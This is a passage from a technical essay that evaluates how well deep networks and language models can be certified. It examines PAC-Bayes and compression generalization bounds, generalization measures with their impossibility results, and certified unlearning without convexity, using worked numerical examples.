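|---|---|---|
| Test error of the trained network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Test error of the randomized network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the randomized network's error | 16.1% | over 100% |

With a divergence of 5,144, the square-root formula gives about 24%. The bound of 16.1% comes from solving the inequality for kl directly, which is more precise when the training error is small. For the six networks trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%.

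Here a bound finally distinguishes learning from memorizing when the architecture and images are the same, which is a substantial scientific result. As a certificate, though, the bound is much weaker than an ordinary test. A test on held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3% on the error of the same randomized networks. If the postal service can tolerate errors on 5% of digits, it could justify using such a network based on the test but not the bound.

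The certificate also covers only the average error of networks drawn from Q. Anyone would rather use the trained network, which makes about half as many errors, but the theorem does not bound its error. If one in ten of the networks drawn from Q misread every digit and the rest misread none, the average error would be 10%, and the trained network might be one of the bad ones. This is very unlikely, and the test shows that it did not happen, but the theorem does not rule it out. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that getting back to a network with fixed weights "may require additional structure".

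### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Even a better bound may not cover the trained network directly. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case, using only a linear classifier, in which no bound of the usual kind can do so.

Each input in their example has a short informative part and a long noisy part. The informative part is 2u when the label y is +1 and −2u when it is −1, where u is a vector of length 1/√n. The noisy part consists of D normally distributed random numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. Training multiplies each of the n training inputs by its label and adds up the results. This gives weights of 2nu on the informative part and the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, on the noisy part. The classifier predicts the sign of the dot product of the weights and the input.

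With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the informative part of a new input contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 in favour of the correct label. The noise in the new input is independent of the noise in the training data, so its contribution is random, with mean zero and standard deviation about 1. The classifier errs only when the noise contribution falls below −4, which happens for about one input in 25,000.

The weights contain a copy of each training input's noise, which adds about 32 to that input's score in favour of the correct label. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and change nothing else, the score falls to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. Yet the altered dataset is as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

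Uniform convergence can't give a useful bound in this case. It lets the developer exclude a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every classifier. On all the others, each classifier's error on the dataset must be close to its true error. Every dataset is the reversed version of some other dataset, so there are too many bad ones to exclude. Whichever datasets the developer excludes, some classifier with a true error near zero is always wrong on one that remains, so the bound must allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. This holds even if the developer considers only the classifiers that training would produce, all of which are good. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous here.

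They saw the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although it did well on random ones.

The theorem covers particular cases and does not rule out informative bounds when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights. It suggests why altered networks are easier to certify. In the linear example, setting the noisy weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters, a small error and an informative bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that compressing or randomizing a deep network removes similar noise. But the bound then applies to the altered classifier, and their theorem shows that in the linear example nobody can extend it to the original. An ordinary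 test evaluates the original classifier directly, and on 10,000 new inputs that classifier would most likely make no errors.

### Language models

Researchers have obtained bounds for language models mainly through compression. In the formula Wilson uses, the bound for a C-bit model is its training error plus roughly √(C ln 2 / 2n). This follows from the same reasoning as PAC-Bayes, with a P that gives a C-bit model a probability of about 2^−C. Because a single compressed model then has positive probability, it doesn't need to be randomized.

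Text creates two further problems. The tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document depend on one another, so they don't count as independent examples. The formula also requires a loss with a known range, but the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is infinite when that probability is zero.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024, first released in December 2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated each whole document as one example. To keep the loss finite, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so C had to be very small. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so that a much shorter list of numbers determined all its weights.

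| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on next-token error | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Bound on loss, in bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on new text | 10.53 | 4.35 | not given |

The certificate proves that the compressed model predicts at least 3.6% of tokens correctly in new documents from the same source. Random guessing would get fewer than one in 10,000 right, so the model must have learned something beyond its training documents. But the compressed model often generates ungrammatical text. The ordinary model has less than half the compressed model's loss, but its bound is vacuous.

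In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count tokens instead. They compare the loss on each token with the average loss over redraws of that token, given the text before it. The difference is zero on average whatever the earlier text was, so the differences tend to cancel out over a long text even though the tokens are not independent. This lets n be the number of tokens, which was 1.2 trillion for their larger dataset.

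With that much data, the model can be much larger. At two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 billion bits, and the compression formula adds about 6 percentage points to its training error. Lotfi and colleagues used two-bit versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, leaving Meta's training unchanged, and certified a next-token error of at most 47.50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.26% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model fits the text better, but its size adds about 20 points to its training error. Unlike the compressed GPT-2, models like these write good text.

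However, the bound covers only contexts that occur in the sampled text, with the next token redrawn. If the text contains "The nurse gave the patient", the bound covers other ways the sentence might have continued, but not a new question that a patient types into a chatbot. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often so uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, that a model can't do well by memory alone. This is a good reason to think that the bound reflects real learning, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to new contexts.

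Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the bound on the same quantity by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They estimated that, with weights rounded to three bits, the bound would typically be about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, the bound of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, and random guessing to choosing among 50,000.

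The bound is loose but informative, and it improves as models grow because the loss varies less and rounding does less damage, while the number of parameters per token stays the same. This helps explain why larger models do not overfit. The certificate still applies only to a model with rounded weights and some random guessing mixed in, on contexts already in the text.

### Certifying one network through another

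A developer who wants a certificate for the network that will actually run needs some way back from the altered one. Bazinet and colleagues provide it by comparing the two. If the developer's network misclassifies an image, then either the altered network, which they call a surrogate, also misclassifies it, or the two disagree. Therefore

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

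Measuring disagreement requires new images but no labels, and a held-out bound can put an upper limit on it. The method makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or training. This improves on several earlier approaches, which apply only to certain kinds of network or contain constants that nobody knows how to compute.

They tried the method on a small network for MNIST and on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for CIFAR-10.

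| How they obtained the bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the network's weights | 3.14 × 10⁸ % | 3.80 × 10²¹ % |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate with a held-out bound | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| *Measured test error of the network* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The norm-based figures are so large because these bounds multiply a factor for every layer. If each of 18 layers contributed a factor of 12, the product would be about 2.7 × 10¹⁹, or 2.7 × 10²¹ percent. Ordinary training increases the bounds further because the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data.

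In both columns, the best certificate uses the least theory. Bazinet and colleagues trained that surrogate on a random part of the training data and tested it on the rest. Their bound is the sum of a held-out bound on the surrogate's errors and a held-out bound on the disagreement. It is so tight because the calculation doesn't include the surrogate's complexity.

A held-out bound on the network itself would be lower still. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, an error rate of 0.50% gives an upper limit of about 0.7%, and 5.84% gives about 6.4%. But the surrogate saves labels. The developer's network can learn from the same labelled images used to test the surrogate. Images that neither has seen are needed only to measure how often the two disagree, and these don't need labels. Where a radiologist has to label every image, this saving could justify a looser bound.

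The comparison is also useful without any surrogate. Suppose a phone maker wants to replace a language model with a version rounded to four bits, which runs faster. Bazinet and colleagues certified that some models rounded this way would disagree with the originals on at most about 2% of product reviews when judging whether a review was positive. With such a certificate, the phone maker would know that the change adds at most about two errors per hundred reviews, even if nobody can certify either model's error.

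Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, build the surrogate from the network itself. It labels a new image by a vote among the training images most similar to it in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds up how often this vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how much the network's answers change when a fifth of the training data is left out. For ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, the three rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With allowances for sampling error, the bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%.

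On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they certified an error of at most 44.6%, against a test error of 19.4%. They know of no earlier informative bound on that dataset for a network trained from scratch and left unmodified. The method failed for a small vision transformer, another kind of image network, where the CIFAR-100 bound was 99.3% although the test error was only 37.1%.

This bound also depends on held-out data. It requires five extra networks, each tested on the fifth of the training set it did not see, and a further set of unlabelled images. Göring and colleagues place their proof close to the "classical hold-out tradition". For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a direct test on 10,000 labelled images would give a limit of less than 5%. Unlike that test, their bound also breaks down where the errors come from. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks with a penalty that pushed images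 of the same class apart in the hidden layers. The networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new images, as expected from the first of the three rates.

### The premise that remained

Better inequalities account for only part of the fall in the bounds from 10²¹% to 12.4%. Researchers also randomized or compressed the network, looked at the data before choosing what to certify, set some of it aside for testing, and dropped conditions that deep networks do not meet. Each change is legitimate if the certificate mentions it. But a buyer who sees only a certified error of 16% will assume that the figure describes the network being sold, when it may describe a randomized or compressed version.

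All of these bounds still need some premise about sampling. For image classifiers, the premise is that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the images the network will later be used on. Independence fails easily. Suppose a hospital has 55,000 scans from only 500 patients, and its network tends to get either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The scans then count as only about 500 independent examples, and the allowance for chance in a held-out bound rises from half a percentage point to about 5.5.

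A change of source can do more damage. Suppose a postal service's reader has a certified error of at most 1.78%, and a tenth of next year's letters come from a region with unfamiliar handwriting. The certificate limits the errors on the other nine tenths but doesn't cover the new letters, so the overall error could be as high as 11.6%. The difference between certificates of 1.78% and 4.83% matters little by comparison.

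Göring and colleagues report that their certificates extend to such a change, because they also obtained informative bounds on ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder set of photographs for the ImageNet classes. But they drew both the reference and test images for those bounds from ImageNet-V2, so the sampling premise still held. The experiment shows only that someone with labelled images from the new source can compute a new bound. It does not show that a certificate from the old source remains valid.

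Held-out tests depend on the same premise, but they are easier to repeat on new data. The postal service can label a few thousand of this month's letters and test the reader again, whereas a bound computed from the training data still describes the letters the reader was trained on.

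## Whether a bound that proves nothing can still guide

A bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent certifies nothing, but people who value bounds as clues can still hope that networks with lower bounds make fewer errors. The bound might be the right quantity multiplied by a needlessly large constant. If every network's bound were a billion times its true error, the bounds would be vacuous but would still rank the networks perfectly.

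The theorems behind the bounds do not imply that networks with smaller bounds make fewer errors, so researchers have to test this by experiment. They call any quantity they hope will track error a "generalization measure", whether or not it comes from a proof.

### Ranking two thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. For the main experiment, they chose three values for each of seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. They stopped each network at about the same low training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted much of the ranking.

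They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For every pair of networks, the measure gains a point if it ranks them in the right order and loses a point if it doesn't. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one.

A high τ can be misleading. In this experiment, a measure that ranked networks correctly by depth and guessed whenever the depths were equal would have had a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings to get a second score, Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

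| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order (ties count half) | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 65% | 0.360 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | 41% | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | 37% | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% | −0.434 |
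| *True gap between test and training error, plus noise* | *0.714* | *86%* | *0.487* |

The spectral bound multiplies the largest factors by which the layers can magnify their inputs. Deeper networks have more of these factors, which tends to raise the bound, but in this experiment they usually generalized better. A developer who always chose the network with the lower spectral bound would have picked the worse one in 77% of pairs. Choosing the one with the higher bound would have worked quite well, but that would mean trusting the experiment over the theorem.

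Sharpness did best. It measures how small a change to the weights, made in the worst possible direction, is enough to raise the training error to 10%. The version at the top of the table is one part that Jiang and colleagues took from a bound, and is not itself a bound. Their results also show that a tighter bound is not necessarily a better guide, because a sharpness bound ranked the networks better than the PAC-Bayes bound even though the sharpness bound is always looser.

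The noise in the table's last row has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about what a developer would get by testing a network with a 15% error rate on 320 held-out images. Such a test would beat every measure in the table over all pairs. Sharpness did slightly better only when a single setting changed.

### Looking for the worst case

Averages over thousands of networks can hide cases where a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalization is only as strong as its weakest part. They tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, examining one change at a time, such as adding a layer while keeping the width, learning rate and data the same. For each change, they trained ten networks without it and ten with it, from different random starts, and compared all 100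 pairs. They left out changes whose effect on the error was too small to distinguish from noise.

None of the 24 measures was reliable across 1.6 million comparisons. For each measure, there was at least one change after which it ranked the networks in the wrong order every time.

This is a strict standard, since a developer might accept a measure that failed for one change in a thousand. But many failures were common, and when the depth changed, many measures were wrong in most cases. One of the better measures, based on PAC-Bayes, did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds rose with the data in small networks, as Nagarajan and Kolter had also found.

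The two studies also disagree about average performance, which should worry a developer more than the worst cases do. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10. On the same dataset, Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. They point to differences between the studies. For example, most of the earlier networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while theirs did not. If such differences explain the disagreement, the measures' success on one family of small image classifiers did not extend even to a closely related family.

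### Same error, different measure

Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple classifier to show that a measure can change when the error does not. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. One bound on the machine's error is proportional to the size of these weights, because small weights mean a wide gap between the classes. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but does not change how the machine classifies any input. The size of the weights is therefore a clue to the error only if they are left as training set them.

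In deep networks, ordinary training choices can interfere in this way. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and computed the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route through the network and adds up the results. They compared two common training methods, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam. With the first, the path norm was around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the data increased. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 100,000 and a million and then fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error barely changed between the three, so a developer who compared path norms across training methods could see a millionfold difference between two networks that are about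 equally good.

The training method influences what a network learns, and Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to it when the network's answers change. But they prove that, for networks with certain normalization layers, two training schedules can produce identical answers at every step while the weights grow far larger under one than the other. A measure that depends on the size of the weights then has two values for the same classifier.

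Other measures were steadier but had other flaws. A PAC-Bayes measure that many consider among the best had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10. In a compression bound from Lotfi and colleagues (2022), the complexity penalty hardly changed with the amount of data, and much of the bound came from errors that the compression introduced. The number of parameters was the steadiest measure, as expected, but it had the wrong sign in the earlier study.

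One measure did pass these tests. It starts from the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. Suppose this probability is e^−1,000 for 10,000 images. The PAC-Bayes inequality, with δ = 0.05, then gives a bound of about 9.6%. If the images are harder and the probability is e^−3,000, the bound is about 26%. With two classes and random labels, the probability is typically no more than about 2^−10,000, so the bound is at least 50%, as it should be. In the experiments of Zhang and Louis, this bound was informative, rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels, and ranked the three datasets correctly.

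However, it passed partly because it doesn't depend on the trained network. Zhang and Louis estimate the probability from a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, which uses only the architecture and the data. If a developer trains the same architecture twice on the same images, once well and once badly, the bound is the same both times. Like Dziugaite and Roy's bound, it also covers a randomly drawn classifier rather than the one the developer will deploy. It may help someone judge how hard a dataset is, but not choose between two training runs.

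### Why no measure works everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of these failures are unavoidable. A bound is tight if it is rarely far above the true error. They call it uniformly tight if this holds for every training algorithm and every source of data.

Suppose there are only 1,000 possible pictures, each with one of two labels, and a network that can label them in any way trains on 500 of them. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling, so its network labels the other 500 correctly and has zero error. A second algorithm also fits the training pictures but labels the rest at random, so its network gets about 250 wrong, an error of 25%. If every labelling of the 1,000 pictures is equally likely to be the true one, the training data and the trained network look the same in both cases. A valid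 bound must therefore be about 25% for both networks, which is far from tight for the first. A single estimate of the error must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that something like this happens for a large share of algorithms and data sources whenever the training set is no more than half the VC dimension. The example also rules out ranking the networks, because nothing in the training data or in the networks' answers shows which is better, given one of each kind. Measures can rank real networks only because real labels follow patterns, such as similar pictures usually having the same label, and because trained networks tend to learn those patterns. How well a particular measure ranks networks therefore depends on the data and the training, so a proof that mentions neither can't establish it.

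A bound could also take the training algorithm into account. But an algorithm can only learn from limited data by favouring some answers over others, and it may pick a favoured answer that fits the training data but is wrong. Gastpar and colleagues work out a case with 11 classes in which such an algorithm gets either everything right or about 91% wrong. Even someone with a complete description of the algorithm could correctly tell which had happened at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The problems in this case are artificial, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may doubt how much their theorems apply to practical bounds.

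Their later work, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. The aim is a bound that is tight on average over a fixed collection of data sources. For some collections, every estimate for algorithms with certain built-in preferences is still off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 1 in 6. But a tight bound exists for any algorithm that is stable enough, meaning that removing several training examples hardly changes its error.

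If training is stable, so that leaving out a tenth of the data hardly changes the error, a developer can train on the other nine tenths, test the result on the held-out tenth, and use the measured error as an estimate for the network trained on all the data. But it is hard to prove that a deep network is stable. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives conditions for networks with the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, but ordinary training need not find those weights. The kind of stability also matters. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes linear models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. Replacing one example can noticeably change such a model, mostly in ways that hardly affect its average error. A certificate based on how much the model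 changes will then be loose, while one based on how much the error changes may not be.

None of these impossibility results apply to a test on held-out data. In the example with 1,000 pictures, testing each network on 50 unseen pictures would reveal no errors in the first and about 25 in the second. Gastpar and colleagues still do not count a validation set as a generalization bound. Their formal reason is that the bounds they study use only the training set and the network. Their main reason is that a measurement after the fact "provides little insight as to why" an algorithm generalizes, whereas a good bound would predict how algorithms behave in many conditions and help people design new algorithms. That rule is sensible for a scientific theory, but in a safety case the measurement matters more than the explanation.

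### From bounding to predicting

A vacuous bound can count as evidence about a network only after someone has shown that it predicts the errors of networks with similar architecture, training and data. These should not be the networks the researcher used to choose the measure, because the best of 40 measures on one set of networks will probably do worse on the next. Zhang and Louis would also require anyone who proposes a measure to report how it changes with a new learning rate or optimizer, with harder data, and with further training after the network has fitted its examples.

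Suppose a hospital group has trained 60 models to read scans and tested each on labelled scans. It now has a new model for a rare disease and has used every labelled scan for training. If sharpness ranked the earlier models well, the new model's sharpness is some evidence of whether it is better or worse than another candidate. But a safety case usually needs to show that the error is below some level, such as 5%, and a ranking can't show that. The group would have to fit a curve that converts sharpness into an error rate and check it on models left out of the fit. If the curve came within two percentage points of the measured error for 57 of the 60 models, the group could attach a rough margin to its prediction for the new one, provided that the rare disease is not much harder to detect than the others.

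That margin would come entirely from the 60 tests, and it would be the same if sharpness had been a hunch with no theorem behind it. A valid bound covers every network that satisfies its premises, including kinds that nobody has built yet, but trust in a predictor has to rest on its record with similar networks. When the group changes to a new architecture, it has to build a new record. A theorem can be a good reason to try a measure, but the spectral bound had one too, and it ranked the networks backwards.

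## What happens to an unlearning certificate when the loss is not convex

Convexity does several jobs in the proof behind Anna's certificate, and researchers can patch only some of them for a deep network.

### The Newton-step recipe

Guo and colleagues introduced the standard method for linear models, and *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) extended it to other convex losses. Guo's method adds noise to the training loss and Sekhari's adds it to the finished weights, but the reasoning is much the same.

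Let w* be the trained weights, which minimize the average loss over all n examples. Let v be the weights that minimize the average loss over the n − m examples left after m are removed. Retraining would find v, but the firm wants to approximate v without retraining.

1. At v, the gradient of the remaining loss is zero. Near w*, the gradient changes at a rate given by the Hessian H. If g is the gradient of the remaining loss at w*, then 0 ≈ g + H(v − w*).
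2. Solving for v gives an estimate, u = w* − H⁻¹g. This is one Newton step.
3. The estimate ignores changes in curvature along the way. If the Hessian has Lipschitz constant M, then ‖u − v‖ ≤ (M/2) · ‖H⁻¹‖ · ‖w* − v‖².
4. Let Δ be a proven upper limit on that error. The firm adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation σ = (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). For ε up to 1, this blurs u and v enough to give an (ε, δ) guarantee.

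Convexity enters in three places. It ensures that a zero gradient occurs only at a global minimum, so a step towards a zero gradient is a step towards v. Strong convexity with constant K keeps ‖H⁻¹‖ at or below 1/K. It also limits the distance from w* to v, which the firm can't measure. The gradient over all the data is zero at w*, so g comes only from the deleted examples. If no example has a gradient longer than G, then g is at most mG/(n − m) long, and v is at most mG/(K(n − m)) away. Together these give

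Δ = (M/2K) · [mG / (K(n − m))]².

Suppose the firm had used logistic regression on a million pictures, with K = 0.1, G = 2 and M = 1/4, and Anna wanted 20 of them deleted. The retrained weights would be within 0.0004 of the old ones, and the Newton step would be within 0.0000002 of the retrained weights. For ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 10,000, the noise would have a standard deviation of less than a millionth, which is too small to affect the model's accuracy, and Anna's certificate would be sound.

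Even convex models can lose this guarantee when they have many parameters. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, consider linear regression with about as many parameters as examples. Earlier proofs required the loss on each example to be both smooth and strongly convex. If the inputs are small enough to keep each example's loss smooth, its strong convexity comes only from its share of the regularization, which is proportional to 1/n. In the logistic example, K might fall from 0.1 to 0.000002, and the formula would give a Δ of 25 million. Pandey and colleagues drop these conditions for a class of linear models and use a different privacy definition, under which one noisy Newton step is again enough. Their proof still needs a convex training problem.

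### Two valleys

Suppose a model has a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.1w. The loss has two valleys, and the 0.1w term makes the left one deeper, so training to the global minimum gives w* = −1.012. If deleting Anna's data changes the loss to (w² − 1)² − 0.1w, the right valley becomes the deeper one, and retraining gives +1.012.

At w*, the gradient of the remaining loss is −0.2 and the curvature is about 8.3. The Newton step moves the weight by 0.2/8.3, or 0.024, to −0.988. The floor of the left valley is now at −0.987, so the step lands very close to the nearest minimum. With M = 24.3 and a shift of 0.025, the error formula gives 24.3/(2 × 8.3) × 0.025², or about 0.0009. An engineer who rounds this up to 0.001 would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.0043 and certify ε = 1.

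The true error is 2.0, which is about 460 standard deviations. The sign of the weight shows whether the firm retrained the model or ran the quick deletion, and the true ε is over 100,000. The engineer could not have noticed the problem by checking the gradient or the curvature at w*, since both look as they would for a convex loss. The mistake was to assume that the retrained minimum must be nearby. The inequality in step 3 is still true, and with the actual distance between the two minima it gives an error of at most 6.

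A smaller deletion wouldn't necessarily move the minimum less. If the original tilt were only 0.00005 and Anna's data had added 0.0001 to it, deleting her data would still reverse the tilt and move the minimum by about 2. With a strongly convex loss, the minimum moves less when the firm deletes less.

However, the example assumes that retraining finds the lowest point, while real training only goes downhill from where it starts. If both runs start at w = −2, both end in the left valley, and the engineer's error of 0.001 is correct. The runs end in different valleys only if they start between −0.025 and 0.025, which happens 1.25% of the time when the starting point is chosen at random between −2 and 2. An outsider who doesn't know the starting point would find the quickly corrected model in the left valley 50.6% of the time and a retrained one there 49.4% of the time, so knowing the valley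 barely helps to tell them apart. Someone who knows the starting point could expose the deletion in those 1.25% of runs, which is still too many for a δ of 1 in 10,000.

The same false premise can make the certificate wrong by a factor of 100,000 or hardly wrong, depending on how training starts and what the attacker knows. For a deep network with millions of weights, nobody has a comparable figure for how often deleting data would lead training to a different basin of the loss.

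### A bound that the weight limit already gives

In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues make two changes to the recipe so that it no longer needs convexity. They add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting the Hessian, which prevents the inverse from blowing up when λ is large enough. They also keep the weights within a distance C of zero during training, so that w* and v can't be more than 2C apart. With λ_min as the lowest curvature at w*, the error of the Newton step is then at most

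2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min).

The proof is correct, but the result is weaker than what the firm knew at the start. The weight limit alone guarantees that w* is within 2C of v. The proof's bound exceeds 2C whenever the fraction (MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min) exceeds 1, which happens whenever λ_min is less than MC. In the non-convex case Zhang and colleagues have in mind, λ_min is negative, so the bound always exceeds 2C. It could fall to 2C or below only if the curvature at w* were strong enough to make the loss convex everywhere within a distance C. The firm could skip the Newton step, add noise to the original weights, and get a better certificate.

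As λ increases, the bound falls toward 2C and the step shrinks toward zero, so the bound is lowest when the procedure leaves the model unchanged. An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows this. The network had C = 20, so the bound's limit was 40.

| λ | Bound on the error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.2 |

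Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that a larger λ clearly reduces the bound, but the bound never falls below 40, and the measured distance to the retrained network hardly changes. At λ = 10,000 the step is tiny, so 26.2 must be close to the distance between the original network and the retrained one. The full Newton step, at λ = 0, ended slightly further from the retrained network.

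The bounds in the table also include an allowance for approximating the inverse Hessian. Zhang and colleagues have since corrected an error in that part of the theorem, but the table's figures fit the uncorrected formula. With the corrected formula and the settings they used, the allowance alone would exceed 2,000 for a network with a million parameters, whatever the value of λ.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) makes a similar criticism. It shows that a procedure that outputs *any* weights within the permitted region can be certified by adding noise proportional to the region's radius, and that the noise in Zhang and colleagues' method grows at least as fast. In the two-valley example with weights limited to between −2 and 2, Δ would be 4. This is large enough to cover the jump to the other valley, but ε = 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 17 on a weight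 whose magnitude never exceeds 2.

### The numbers on the certificate

Zhang and colleagues set both Lipschitz constants to 1 and λ_min to 0. The theorem requires λ to exceed the norm of the Hessian, but they used λ = 1 for their MNIST network, where they estimated that norm at about 12. They argue that the bound remains valid because it gets larger as λ gets smaller. But if the curvature in some direction were −5, then λ + λ_min would be −4, and the formula would give a negative distance.

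They first chose a noise level that kept the network accurate, then calculated the ε they could claim. They report values of ε between 100 and 5,000, for δ between 0.1 and 1. In one experiment they fixed ε at 1,000, which allows one network to be e^1,000 times as likely after deletion as after retraining, a ratio with 435 digits. At δ = 1, the guarantee excludes nothing, as is true of any certificate.

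Even these values look too low for the CIFAR-10 network. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, and Δ is more than 40. At δ = 0.1, the recipe's formula gives an ε of at least 90,000. That formula holds only for ε up to 1, and the exact value is far larger.

Zhang and colleagues defend the certificate by writing that it holds whatever values they choose for the constants. This is partly true, because with bounded weights and Gaussian noise, some finite ε exists for any positive δ, even if nobody knows M. But Anna was promised a particular ε, and knowing only that some finite ε exists would be of little use to her.

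They also defend the method by its results. They deleted 1,000 random images from each of three networks and tested the resulting networks in two ways. First, they ran a membership-inference attack, in which a trained classifier guesses whether a given image was in the training data. Second, they trained each network on the deleted images again and counted how many passes it needed to relearn them. Quick relearning suggests that the network had retained some information about the images.

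| | Retrained | Newton step with noise | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: attack accuracy | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| MNIST: passes to relearn | 25 | 24 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10: attack accuracy | 79.8% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10: passes to relearn | 17 | 25 | 14 |
| House numbers: attack accuracy | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| House numbers: passes to relearn | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The attack scored within a tenth of a point of the same against their method as against retraining, and their method ran over 10 times faster. But the attack also did about equally well against simple fine-tuning on the remaining data, which comes with no guarantee. It scored 93% even against a network that never saw the deleted images, so it is a poor measure of what a network remembers. The relearning test separated the methods better, but only after the researchers picked a loss threshold that made the differences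 visible. With their original threshold, most networks recovered in a single pass. Taking 25 passes where a retrained network takes 17 is also not a success, because the aim is to resemble the retrained network.

Accuracy on the deleted images is a simpler check, and its results are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, the original network classified 88.0% of those images correctly, the network after certified deletion 87.8%, and a retrained network 82.7%. The results varied by about 3 points between runs, so this result alone is not conclusive. But Mu and Klabjan saw the same pattern when they ran the method on a network that labels photographs of celebrities as male or female. They deleted about 2% of the data, all of it from a few celebrities, and measured the network's AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) on those people's photographs. The AUC fell from 0.9956 to 0.9949 after the certified deletion.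 A network retrained without those celebrities, using Mu and Klabjan's training method, scored 0.946. The certified procedure seems to have barely changed the network.

Deletion isn't guaranteed to save time either. On a smaller network that predicts the length of hospital stays, Mu and Klabjan measured 294 seconds for the Newton-based deletion and 266 seconds for the original training.

### Audits

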